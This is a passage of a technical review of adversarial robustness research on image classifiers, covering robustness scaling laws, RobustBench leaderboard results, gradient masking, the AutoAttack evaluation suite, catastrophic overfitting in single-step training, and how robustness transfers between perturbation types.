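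This result seems strange because the generator had learned from the same 50,000 photographs, so its pictures contain no new facts about cats or trucks. Wu and colleagues credit the variety of the pictures with preventing overfitting, which fits the evidence on robust overfitting. A network trained a thousand times on the same 50,000 images can memorize how to handle the attacks on each one, but it can't do that with 50 million. The generator also fills in the space between real images in its own way, and the result suggests that it does this well enough to be useful, though nobody has a worked-out theory of why.

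### Scaling laws for robustness

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory tried to find out how far this could go. They fitted a *scaling law*, a formula for how the loss falls as networks and datasets grow. They trained eight WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images, showing each image essentially once. The images came from seven generator settings of very different quality, with Fréchet inception distances (FID) from 1.65 to 35.5. FID measures quality by comparing the statistics of generated and real images, and is zero when they agree.

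The group trained all the networks against ten steps of PGD at 8/255, using the TRADES loss. To save computation, it tested most of them with forty steps of PGD, which gives accuracy figures about one point higher than AutoAttack does. The project took 238 training runs.

The formula they relied on most gives the test loss L for a network with N parameters, trained on D images with an FID of F:

L = A / N^0.24 + B (1 + F)^−0.28 / D^0.23 + E (1 + F)^0.16

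The fitted constants are A = 6.69, B = 9.89 and E = 0.48. The A term shrinks as the network grows, and the B term shrinks as the dataset grows. E depends only on the quality of the images, so scaling cannot bring the loss below it. L is the TRADES loss, which combines clean and adversarial error. The group converted L to robust accuracy with a line fitted to their own results, 1.2575 − 0.7496 L.

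With the largest network in the study and 100 million images from the best generator, the three terms of the loss are 0.06 for network size, 0.11 for the number of images and 0.56 for the floor. They total 0.73, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 71%. The floor makes up more than three-quarters of the loss. Halving the first term takes a network 18 times as large, and halving the second takes 20 times as many images. With that generator, even infinite scale would raise robust accuracy only to about 84%. With perfect images (F = 0), the floor is 0.48 and accuracy levels off near 90%.

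#### Tests of the formula

The formula accurately predicted the loss for two generator settings that the group had left out of the fit, but it fitted poorly when they included the worst setting. The formula implies that increasing the network and the dataset at about the same rate reaches a given loss with the least compute. By that standard, earlier record holders had trained networks that were too large on too few images.

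Bartoldson and colleagues acted on this by training a network of 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, with the same computing budget as the 2023 record. It reached 71.6% under AutoAttack, about a point more. Another network, trained only on generated images, reached 71.7%. Their largest run trained a network of 366 million parameters on 500 million images, 300 million of them distinct, with real photographs mixed in. This network reached 73.71% under AutoAttack, compared with a previous record of 71.07%, and had a clean accuracy of 93.68%.

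The plateau is much less certain than these results because no experiment came near it. The lowest losses in the study were around 0.7, so the estimate is reliable only if both the formula and the straight line from loss to accuracy hold well outside the range of the data. The estimate also depends on which formula is used. A more complicated version, fitted to all seven generator settings at once, has a loss floor of 0.52, which corresponds to 87% accuracy on the same straight line. WideResNets trained in this way seem likely to level off at an accuracy somewhere in the eighties. Bartoldson and colleagues say that someone should test whether another architecture or training method has the same limit.

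They estimated that human performance is around 90% and that reaching it would take roughly 10^30 arithmetic operations. That would occupy 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024 for about 3,000 years, and it is several hundred million times the computation their record network needed. An estimate so close to a plateau is very sensitive to small errors in the fit, but even if it were wrong by a factor of a thousand, scaling this recipe would not close the gap in practice.

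### Do the attacked images still fit their labels?

A plateau below 100% could be an artefact of the formula, or it could mean that part of the test is impossible. Bartoldson and colleagues investigated this using the 2,629 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack, including those it got wrong without any attack. Three people classified the attacked versions of all 2,629, marked each answer as low or high confidence, and then did the same for the clean originals. GPT-4 also classified the attacked versions.

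People correctly classified about 64% of the attacked images on average, roughly 25 points below their score on the originals. If they made no mistakes on the 7,371 images that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.5%. The estimate of human performance comes from this calculation and is nearly equal to the plateau of the scaling law.

The group then counted an attacked image as invalid unless at least two of the four labellers, or one confident person, had labelled it correctly. This rule made 727 images invalid, about 7% of the test set. Most were ambiguous, with no clear object left in them. In 39% of the invalid images, though, most of the people and the network gave the same wrong answer, because the attack had in effect changed the object into a different animal or vehicle. Without the invalid images, the network's accuracy was 79.5% and people's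 estimated accuracy was 96.5%.

Three labellers are enough to establish that such images exist. If several people who know the ten classes and have unlimited time cannot find the horse in a picture labelled "horse", the label is wrong for any practical purpose. Evidently, changes within the 8/255 budget sometimes alter the true label, although the budget is usually justified by the assumption that they don't. Attacks during training can cause the same problem. The group shows a horse that looks like a cross between a horse and a dog after ten steps of PGD, and adversarial training would still train the model to label it "horse".

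The percentages are less reliable. All three labellers belonged to the research group and knew they were looking at attacked images. Nobody labelled the other 7,371 images, so the 90.5% figure is calculated as if the labellers had got all of those right. However, they also mislabelled about a tenth of the clean originals, so the attack did not cause all of their errors.

A more basic problem with treating 90% as a ceiling is that the attack was designed to fool one particular network, and people were only shown the resulting images. Adversarial examples for a standard network rarely fool a person who has time to look. Those for a robust network fool people more often, because the attacker has to change features that people also use. Attacking an even more robust network might produce more invalid images, and an attack designed to fool people directly might lower their score well below 90%.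 The close match between the human score and the plateau may be a coincidence.

### The records as of late 2026

The 73.71% network of Bartoldson and colleagues is still first on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, although the second-place entry has a higher AutoAttack score. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) makes a small addition to a network that has already been trained. For every channel of internal values, it computes the mean and standard deviation over the training set, then replaces any value close to the mean with the mean itself. If a channel has a mean of 2.0 and the cutoff is 0.1, for example, every value between 1.9 and 2.1 becomes 2.0. The idea is that small variations around the mean are of little use to the classifier but can be exploited by an attacker.

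Adding the MeanSparse operator to the network of Bartoldson and colleagues raised AutoAttack accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28% and left clean accuracy at 93.60%. But the operator is flat around the mean, so its gradient there is zero, which hides useful information from a gradient attack. RobustBench reports that when the attacker replaces the flat stretch with a usable slope, accuracy falls to 73.10%, lower than without the operator. An earlier MeanSparse entry and the one on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard show the same pattern. The apparent record was therefore probably an artifact of AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a study of the leaderboard's clean accuracies, ranks models by AutoAttack alone and so still lists MeanSparse as the most robust.

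The vision transformers of Wu and colleagues have a stronger claim to the record, though they are absent from RobustBench. The largest has 302 million parameters and reached 74.97% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with a clean accuracy of 95.76%. It was trained on about 500 million images, as many as Bartoldson and colleagues used, but only 50 million of the generated images were distinct and their quality was slightly lower. For a WideResNet of that size and training length, the scaling law predicts about 73% under the weaker PGD test. Changing the architecture was therefore enough to exceed the prediction, though only by a few points. Earlier transformers had done poorly on CIFAR-10, which Wu and colleagues attribute to overfitting on too little data.

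On CIFAR-100, the same approach reached 44.07% robust and 82.45% clean accuracy. The leaderboard's best entry, by Wang, Pang and colleagues, has 42.67% robust and 75.22% clean accuracy. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes and only 500 real training images for each, remains far lower than on CIFAR-10.

The largest gain in robustness has been on ImageNet. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with a billion parameters on DataComp-1B, about 1.3 billion captioned pictures from the web. Since the pictures have no class labels, the network learned to match each attacked picture to a separate text model's representation of its caption. To save computation, they used tiny versions of the pictures and a two-step attack for most of the training, then full-sized pictures and a three-step attack for a short final phase.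 The network reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 and 83.9% on clean pictures, compared with 59.6% and 78.9% for the previous best network, but took about twelve times as much computation to train.

Their smaller runs separate the effects of network size and data. On the ordinary ImageNet training set, going from a large transformer to a huge one added only 0.2 points of accuracy under twenty-step PGD. With ImageNet-21K, a collection of 13 million pictures, and a longer schedule, the same increase in size added 2.2 points. The larger collection alone raised the large transformer's accuracy by 1.4 points when the number of training steps stayed the same. These PGD figures somewhat overstate robustness. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports that AutoAttack accuracy on RobustBench's ImageNet models was typically two to six points lower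 than accuracy under a hundred steps of PGD.

The table collects the leading results. The last column gives RobustBench's figure for an attack adapted to the model, where there is one.

| Benchmark | Model | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Under adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Vision transformer, Wu and colleagues | 95.76% | 74.97% | |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet, Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% | |
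| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | The same WideResNet with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Vision transformer, Wu and colleagues | 82.45% | 44.07% | |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | WideResNet, Wang, Pang and colleagues | 75.22% | 42.67% | |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | The same WideResNet with MeanSparse | 75.13% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Vision transformer, Wang, Li and colleagues | 83.9% | 71.0% | |
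| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin transformer with MeanSparse | 78.80% | 62.12% | |

The pace has slowed since then. Bunzel noted in July 2026 that the newest model on RobustBench was from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists the networks by Bartoldson and colleagues and by Wang, Pang and colleagues as the leaders on the two CIFAR benchmarks.

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports the year's highest figures, 76.63% on CIFAR-10 and 50.44% on CIFAR-100 at 8/255, for a model that does not use adversarial training. The model makes random choices each time it classifies an image, so the evaluation used a version of AutoAttack for randomized models, which averaged the gradient over twenty runs. The figures in the table come from a different test. Averaging over too few runs makes the gradient noisy and the attack weaker.

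## Re-evaluations with stronger and gradient-free attacks

The accuracies in the previous section are upper bounds, because a better search of the same perturbation set may find more adversarial examples. For networks trained against PGD on photographs, stronger attacks since 2017 have lowered the figures by only a few percentage points. Many other defences, including some forms of adversarial training that use less compute, lost far more accuracy, often because the original attack had relied on misleading gradients.

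### Gradient masking and its signs

In gradient masking, the gradient is zero, random or points the wrong way, so an attacker cannot follow it to the adversarial examples that exist. Scaling up a network's scores can be enough to cause this. Suppose a network gives the correct class a score of 3 and the only other class a score of 1. Converting the scores to probabilities gives 0.88 and 0.12, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is proportional to the 0.12. If all the network's scores are multiplied by 100, every prediction stays the same, so the same adversarial examples exist, but the 0.12 shrinks to about 10^−87. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds that to zero, so the gradient PGD computes is also zero.

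Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that a gradient attack on the cross-entropy loss overestimated the robustness of a published CIFAR-10 defence. The attack left the defence's accuracy at 79.7%, barely below its clean accuracy of 81.3%, but other attacks with the same budget reduced it to 40.2%.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list five signs of masking:

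- A one-step attack does better than a multi-step attack.
- A transfer or gradient-free attack does better than a white-box gradient attack.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none.
- An attack with an unlimited budget fails on some images.
- A much larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

None of these signs should appear if the gradient attack is working. An attacker with full access can do everything that an attacker without gradients can, and an attacker with no limit on changes to the picture can replace it entirely. But a defence may show none of the signs and still mask its gradients. Athalye and colleagues said that their list might not cover every case, and *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) criticizes later researchers for treating it as a conclusive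 test.

### Why one-step training can fail

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained an ImageNet network on FGSM examples. The network was more accurate on pictures altered by FGSM (86% to 89%) than on clean ones (76.6%), an effect they named *label leaking*. FGSM uses the correct label to compute a simple, predictable alteration, and they believed the network had learned to recognize it. When they trained and tested with a one-step attack that does not use the correct label, accuracy was 77.3% on clean pictures and 72% to 73% on altered ones.

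Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, observed label leaking even when the attack had no access to the correct labels. They attribute this to one-step training, which changes the loss around each image until the gradient there poorly predicts the loss a short distance away. A step along the gradient can then even lower the loss.

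Catastrophic overfitting, the sudden loss of robustness to multi-step attacks, is the more damaging failure. Wong and colleagues could cause or prevent it on CIFAR-10 by changing only the starting point and size of the single attack step used in training. They tested each network against 50-step PGD with ten random starts and a budget of 8/255.

| Start | Step size | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
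|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Random point | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random point | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random point | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

In both failures, the network trains almost entirely on changes of the maximum size. A step of 8/255 from the original image changes nearly every pixel value by exactly 8/255. A step of 16/255 from any random start always reaches or overshoots that limit, and the program cuts any excess back to it. With a random start and a step of 10/255, about three-eighths of the pixel values end up inside the limit. Wong and colleagues suggest that the failed networks overfit to the narrower set of changes.

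In catastrophic overfitting, the network overfits to the weak attack used in training, not to the training images as the name might suggest. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes a CIFAR-10 run in which, around the thirteenth pass through the data, accuracy under FGSM jumped on both training and test images, while test accuracy under ten-step PGD collapsed. The same paper found the problem with a one-step version of another attack, DeepFool, so it is not limited to FGSM.

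Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved copies of a network every hundred minibatches to observe the collapse. Between two consecutive copies, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.82 to 0.00, where 1 means they agree and 0 means they are at right angles. By then the training attack was practically harmless, so the network was in effect learning from clean images. The collapse did not show up even under three-step PGD, which gave a robust accuracy of 86%.

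Pan also moved the weights gradually from a running average, which had stayed robust, to their values after the collapse. Along the way, the network lost about three-quarters of its robustness, but the training loss varied by at most 7.5%, so training to minimize that loss would do little to reverse the change.

#### Later remedies

Stopping early helps, but when Wong and colleagues stopped the two failing runs before the collapse, the networks had 39% and 40% robust accuracy and only 71% clean accuracy. Other remedies change the attack. FGSM moves a pixel value by the full budget even when the gradient is almost zero and its sign is little more than noise. *ZeroGrad* (Golgooni, Saberi and colleagues, 2021) sets such small gradients to zero, so the attack leaves those pixels unchanged.

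More recently, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compared the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that triggers a particular response from a network. They repair the affected network's weights with methods from backdoor research, such as fine-tuning and penalizing unusually large weights.

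Pan's single-step method resets the weights to their running average whenever robust accuracy drops on held-out images. Without resets, it collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs. With them, none of four runs collapsed, and accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.45%, about the same as PGD training with weight averaging in Pan and Yao's comparison. Resets are not enough for plain FGSM training, because the averaged weights eventually drift too. Single-step training can evidently work, but only with regular checks against a multi-step attack.

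### The defences of 2018

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference that had been presented as robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks defeated six of these seven completely and one partially, within the budgets the defenders had stated.

One of the seven, *thermometer encoding*, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change to the pixel usually leaves the code unchanged, so the gradient is useless. The encoding's designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, about 8/255. Athalye and colleagues ran the network normally but replaced the encoding with a smooth ramp when they computed the gradient. Their attack reduced accuracy to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieved without the encoding.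 The original tests had already shown a warning sign, since a transfer attack lowered accuracy to 67%, further than the white-box attack did.

Other defences made random choices each time they classified an image. *Stochastic activation pruning* switches off randomly chosen units, and its original tests used only a single gradient step. A longer attack that averaged the gradient over ten random draws at each step reduced the defence's accuracy to zero.

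The two defences without masked gradients were forms of adversarial training. Na and colleagues had claimed little robustness for their version, which kept 15% accuracy at a budget of 0.015. Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network kept 47% at 0.031, and Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims made for it. They point out that gradient attacks succeed on some images, as they should when gradients are informative, and that Mądry and colleagues had already tested for all five signs of masked gradients.

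PGD training probably discourages masking because it recomputes the gradient several times. A network can defeat FGSM by making the gradient misleading at a single point, but that is not enough against seven steps from a random start. The thermometer network was also trained against a multi-step attack, but that attack worked poorly on the encoding. The training attack must be able to find the damaging changes, which depends only partly on the number of steps.

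### AutoAttack

New attacks designed for each defence are hard to compare, and researchers often tune attacks on their own defences badly. Croce and Hein therefore built AutoAttack, which runs with the same settings on every model. It combines four attacks:

- *APGD-CE* is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size. It starts with large steps and halves them when too few raise the loss, then continues from the best point so far.
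- *Targeted APGD-DLR* uses the same search with a different loss and aims at nine wrong classes in turn. In its basic form, the loss divides the correct class's lead over its nearest rival by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by 100 therefore changes nothing.
- *Targeted FAB* uses gradients to look for the smallest change that alters the prediction.
- *Square Attack* needs no gradients. It tries random changes to square patches and keeps those that help, using up to 5,000 queries per image.

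An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic models, and for all but one they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8.

The robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' 2017 CIFAR-10 network fell from 47.04% to 44.04%. The table compares this network with three others. Bilateral adversarial training is a fast variant of adversarial training from 2019. K-winners-take-all keeps only the largest values in each layer, which makes the network's output discontinuous.

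| Model | Originally reported | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, CIFAR-10 | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Bilateral training, CIFAR-10 | 58.6% | 59.1% | 33.6% | 31.2% | 64.2% | 29.4% |
| k-winners-take-all, CIFAR-10 | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |
| PGD training, MNIST | 89.6% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 93.7% | 88.6% | 88.5% |

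On the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, the three gradient attacks left nearly the same accuracy and Square Attack was much weaker, as expected without gradient masking. Bilateral training looked better than PGD training until the attacker changed the loss function. A gradient-free attack alone would have missed this weakness, since Square Attack left the bilaterally trained network's accuracy at 64.2%. For k-winners-take-all, Square Attack was the strongest of the four attacks, a clear sign of gradient masking. Croce and colleagues later reduced that defense's accuracy to 7.4% by running Square Attack from thirty random starts instead of one.

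### What RobustBench excludes

AutoAttack can fail on unusual models, so RobustBench restricts which ones may enter. It excludes three kinds of defence:

- models whose gradient with respect to the input is generally zero, for example because they round the input
- models that make random choices when they classify an image
- models that solve an optimization problem for each image they classify.

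Croce and colleagues say that such defences often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust, and that no standard test works well for all of them. RobustBench now adds that defences with concrete provable guarantees can make a model substantially more robust.

These rules exclude some methods that might work. For example, the randomized model with the highest CIFAR-10 figure of 2026 is ineligible, however robust it is. The rules also admit some models that mask their gradients, such as k-winners-take-all. AutoAttack therefore prints a warning when Square Attack lowers accuracy by over 0.2 points more than the gradient attacks did.

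### The MNIST exception

Square Attack was also the strongest attack on nearly all the MNIST networks that Croce and Hein tested, by 0.6 to 5.6 points over the next best attack. Tramèr and Boneh found much more severe gradient masking when they attacked an ℓ∞-trained MNIST network with changes measured in other norms.

A network trained with PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 kept 91.1% accuracy under that kind of attack. For ℓ2 changes of up to 2, which it had not been trained on, its accuracy was 78.1% under PGD but only 14.0% under the Boundary Attack, which uses only predicted labels. The PGD result had therefore greatly overstated its ℓ2 robustness. Similarly, for ℓ1 changes of up to 10, accuracy was 66.9% under a gradient attack and 15.0% under the gradient-free Pointwise Attack. Under the best attack for each image, accuracy was 12.1% in ℓ1 and 11.3% in ℓ2, compared with 12.4% and 8.5% for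 a standard network.

The explanation lies in the network's first layer. Almost all its filters have very small weights, but three have a single large weight and act as thresholds:

z = max(0, α(x − t))

Here x is a pixel value, α is a positive constant, and t is 0.3 for two of the filters and 0.7 for the third. With a threshold of 0.3 and α = 1, an ℓ∞ attacker can raise a black pixel to at most 0.3, which leaves the output at zero, so the filter removes the whole change. Raising the pixel to 0.8 gives an output of 0.5. An attacker can do this to six pixels with an ℓ2 budget of 2, or to twelve with an ℓ1 budget of 10.

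The gradient does not help the attacker find those pixels. Most MNIST pixels are black, which puts them below the threshold, where the output is constant and the gradient is exactly zero. The loss is roughly a step function, and PGD starts on a flat part with almost no indication of which changes would reach the next step. A gradient-free attack can try large changes directly and check whether the prediction changes.

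The same problem did not appear on CIFAR-10, whose photographs have few pure black or white pixels. An ℓ∞-trained network had less than 20% accuracy against the ℓ1 gradient attacks and 52.7% against the Pointwise Attack.

#### Masking learned from PGD itself

Tramèr and Boneh trained networks against gradient attacks in ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2, so training could include large changes to single pixels. The networks still learned threshold filters, which protected them against ℓ∞ changes but kept the training attack from finding the damaging ℓ1 and ℓ2 changes. When an attacker could choose any of the three norms and also use gradient-free methods, accuracy was 49.9% or 52.4%, depending on how training combined the attacks.

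This result contradicts the earlier belief that training against a strong multi-step attack prevents gradient masking. Training minimizes the loss at the points PGD finds, and a network can achieve this by making high-loss points harder for PGD to find.

Networks trained on ℓ1 or ℓ2 alone did not learn this trick, although it would have lowered their training loss. The ℓ2-trained network was less accurate than the ℓ∞-trained one under ℓ2 PGD, at 74.7%, but under all the ℓ2 attacks it kept 71.8% accuracy, compared with 11.3% for the ℓ∞-trained network. It was more robust because its training had minimized the loss less well. Tramèr and Boneh suggest training on gradient-free attacks or extending methods that prove robustness, and warn that either may require a lot of resources.

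### Tests of the leading networks

RobustBench lists the lowest accuracy anyone has reported for each network next to its AutoAttack score. For the top CIFAR-10 entry, both figures are still 73.71%. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench reports that a newer attack, MALT, lowered the top entry's score from 42.67% to 42.66%. Several DeepMind networks were also tested with an attack that targets many wrong classes, and none lost more than 0.13 points.

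Entries that add a special component to an adversarially trained network have done worse. One with a layer based on differential equations scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, but only 64.20% when the attacker also used adversarial examples computed on the network the entry was built from. MeanSparse, whose flat stretches hide the gradient much as the MNIST thresholds do, lost about two percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10.

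These comparisons depend on someone having tried a better attack, so identical figures are weaker evidence than a failed attempt to break the model. Ordinary adversarial training can also mask gradients. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reviews 2025 work by Li and colleagues showing that TRADES can do this with certain combinations of batch size, learning rate and penalty strength.

Talluri also screened ten CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench for masking and flagged two. The test is doubtful because it takes a large average gradient as a sign of masking, which often makes gradients vanish. A large gradient may just mean that small changes affect the loss strongly, and the two flagged networks were the least robust of the ten. One was the fast single-step network of Wong and colleagues. In Croce and Hein's tests, gradient attacks reduced its accuracy to 43.2% and Square Attack only to 53.3%, whereas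 masking would make the gradient attacks the weaker ones.

### A new search or a new perturbation set

PGD-trained networks for photographs lose far more accuracy when the attacker is allowed new kinds of perturbation than when it uses a new method to search the same set. AutoAttack lowered the 2017 CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under attack by three points. Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 network kept 71.0% accuracy under ℓ∞ changes of 4/255, but only 16.4% when the attacker could choose between those and ℓ1 changes of 2000/255. Talluri's ten networks lost 23.5 points on average when the attacker could choose the most damaging norm. These drops depend on the budgets, since a large enough budget in any norm defeats any classifier, but the difference is too big for budgets alone to explain.

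A new search method alone can destroy the protection of defences with masked gradients. The networks for which Wong and colleagues' one-step training failed had no robustness to PGD, even within the perturbation budget used in training. On MNIST, the attacker had to change both the search method and the norm. Tramèr and Boneh's ℓ∞-trained network lost nothing to a gradient-free search within its ℓ∞ limit and 13 points to PGD in ℓ2, but about 80 points to the ℓ2 attacks that included a gradient-free search.

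## Cross-attack experiments: models trained on one attack and tested on others

Adversarial training against one type of perturbation usually gives some protection against others, but how much varies widely between pairs of attacks. Networks trained on ℓ2 perturbations resist ℓ∞ perturbations fairly well, but networks trained on ℓ∞ perturbations do much worse against ℓ1 and ℓ2 ones. Neither kind of training protects much against rotation or warping. The shapes of the perturbation sets partly explain this pattern.

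### How much the perturbation sets overlap

The table takes three CIFAR-10 budgets from the literature and gives the largest change that each one permits, by three measures.

| Budget | Largest change to one value | Largest ℓ2 length | Largest sum of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 0.03 | 1.74 | 96.4 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 27.7 |
| ℓ1, 2000/255 | 1 | 2.78 | 7.8 |

Each set includes changes that lie outside the other two. The ℓ2 length of 1.74 is an extreme case, but even a random point in the ℓ∞ set has an ℓ2 length of about 1.0, twice the ℓ2 budget. Training only on the ℓ2 set therefore covers almost none of the ℓ∞ set. If a network trained this way resists ℓ∞ attacks, it has generalized beyond its training.

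When an attack's budget is small enough, every change it can make also fits within another attack's budget. For example, an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 covers every ℓ1 change of up to 0.5. *Not So Robust After All* (Garaev, Rasheed and Khan, 2023) tested two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks against an attack with that ℓ1 budget, and neither lost any accuracy. The paper counts this as resistance to an unseen attack, but the budget was about a sixteenth of the one in the table, and ordinary ℓ2 training would already cover all of it.

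An adversarial patch, a small region that the attacker may repaint completely, lies far outside all three sets. A patch of 5 by 5 pixels on a CIFAR-10 image covers 75 values, and changing each by the maximum gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 8.7. High robust accuracy within the usual budgets therefore does not show whether a model resists patches.

Two linear models show how training on one norm can work against another. Suppose the first puts a weight of 1 on a single input and the second puts a weight of 0.1 on each of 100 inputs. An ℓ∞ attack with budget ε lowers the first model's score by ε and the second's by 10ε. An ℓ1 attack with the same budget lowers the first score by ε and the second by only 0.1ε. An ℓ2 attack lowers both by ε. So ℓ∞ training favours relying on a few inputs, ℓ1 training favours relying on many, and ℓ2 training favours neither model. Tramèr and Boneh proved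 that for some simple kinds of data, no classifier can resist both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks.

### Transfer on CIFAR-10

Robustness to one attack conflicts less with robustness to another in real networks than in this example. Tramèr and Boneh trained each CIFAR-10 network on one attack and tested it on others. The attacks could change an image by up to 4/255 in ℓ∞ norm, change it by up to 2000/255 in ℓ1 norm, or rotate it by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to 3 pixels.

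Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, did the same with larger budgets (8/255 in ℓ∞ and 1 in ℓ2) and used AutoAttack for both norms. They added two attacks that are not bounded by either norm, one that warps the image by moving its pixels slightly and one that shifts its colours.

| Study | Training attack | Clean accuracy | Under the training attack | Under other attacks |
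|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and Boneh | ℓ∞ | 92.0% | 71.0% | ℓ∞ or ℓ1: 16.4%; ℓ∞ or rotation: 8.7% |
| Tramèr and Boneh | ℓ1 | 90.8% | 66.2% | ℓ∞: 53.4%; ℓ∞ or ℓ1: 53.1% |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | ℓ∞ | 86.8% | 49.0% | ℓ2: 19.2%; warping: 4.8%; recolouring: 54.5% |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | ℓ2 | 85.0% | 47.8% | ℓ∞: 39.5%; warping: 7.8%; recolouring: 53.5% |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | Warping | 86.2% | 53.9% | ℓ∞: 0.1%; ℓ2: 0.2%; recolouring: 5.1% |
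| Laidlaw and colleagues | Recolouring | 93.4% | 65.0% | ℓ∞: 8.5%; ℓ2: 3.9%; warping: 0.0% |

Under "ℓ∞ or ℓ1", the attacker could use whichever of the two attacks worked on each image. Standard networks kept 5.9% accuracy under rotation and at most 0.4% under every other attack.

Robustness transfers better from ℓ1 or ℓ2 training to ℓ∞ attacks than in the reverse direction. A fair measure of transfer compares a network's accuracy under an attack with that of a network trained on that attack. Under ℓ∞ attacks, the ℓ1-trained network reached 75% of the accuracy of an ℓ∞-trained network, and the ℓ2-trained network reached 81%. The ℓ∞-trained networks reached only 25% of the accuracy of an ℓ1-trained network under ℓ1 attacks, and 40% of the accuracy of an ℓ2-trained network under ℓ2 attacks.

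One possible reason is that the ℓ1 budget allowed larger changes, with an ℓ2 length of up to 2.78, compared with at most 0.87 for an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. But that can't be the whole explanation, because ℓ2 training transferred well to ℓ∞ attacks in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments, even though the ℓ∞ attacker could make longer changes than the ℓ2 attacker.

The ℓ1-trained network kept 53.4% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks and 53.1% when the attacker could choose between ℓ∞ and ℓ1. So the ℓ1 attack succeeded on almost no images where the ℓ∞ attack had failed.

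The size of the budget matters as much as the norm. The ℓ∞-trained network that Garaev and colleagues tested kept 66% accuracy under ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5, compared with 19.2% in the table for changes of up to 1.0. The networks were different, and the table's figure comes from AutoAttack, which is stronger than the plain PGD that Garaev and colleagues used, but the difference in budget probably accounts for much of the gap.

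#### Why ℓ1 attacks beat ℓ∞ training

Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) tested whether ℓ1 attacks succeed by changing individual values more than the ℓ∞ set allows. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, they fixed the total change an ℓ1 attack could make and then capped the change to any single value. Against standard networks, every attack kept at least 95% of its success under some cap of 32/255 or less, because it could spread the same total change over more values.

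Results differed for two ℓ∞-trained transformers, one for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet. The success of APGD, the step-size scheme that AutoAttack uses, fell below 95% of its uncapped level under every cap, even the loosest, 64/255. The attack evidently needed the large changes to individual values that ℓ∞ training leaves out. However, a second ℓ1 attack kept its full success on the ImageNet transformer with a cap of only 4/255.

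In the same experiment, training against ℓ∞ attacks also gave substantial protection against ℓ1 attacks. With an ℓ1 budget of 4 and no cap, APGD fooled a standard CIFAR-10 network on 96% of the images the network had classified correctly. It fooled the ℓ∞-trained transformer on 28.5% and an ℓ1-trained network on under 9%. These networks had different architectures, so the figures are only a rough guide to the effect of training.

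#### MNIST

On MNIST, training on ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacks gives some robustness to the other but almost none to ℓ∞ attacks. Tramèr and Boneh's ℓ2-trained network had 68.0% accuracy under ℓ1 attacks, compared with 78.5% for their ℓ1-trained network. The ℓ1-trained network had 50.6% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks, compared with 71.8% for the ℓ2-trained one. Both had less than 1% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks.

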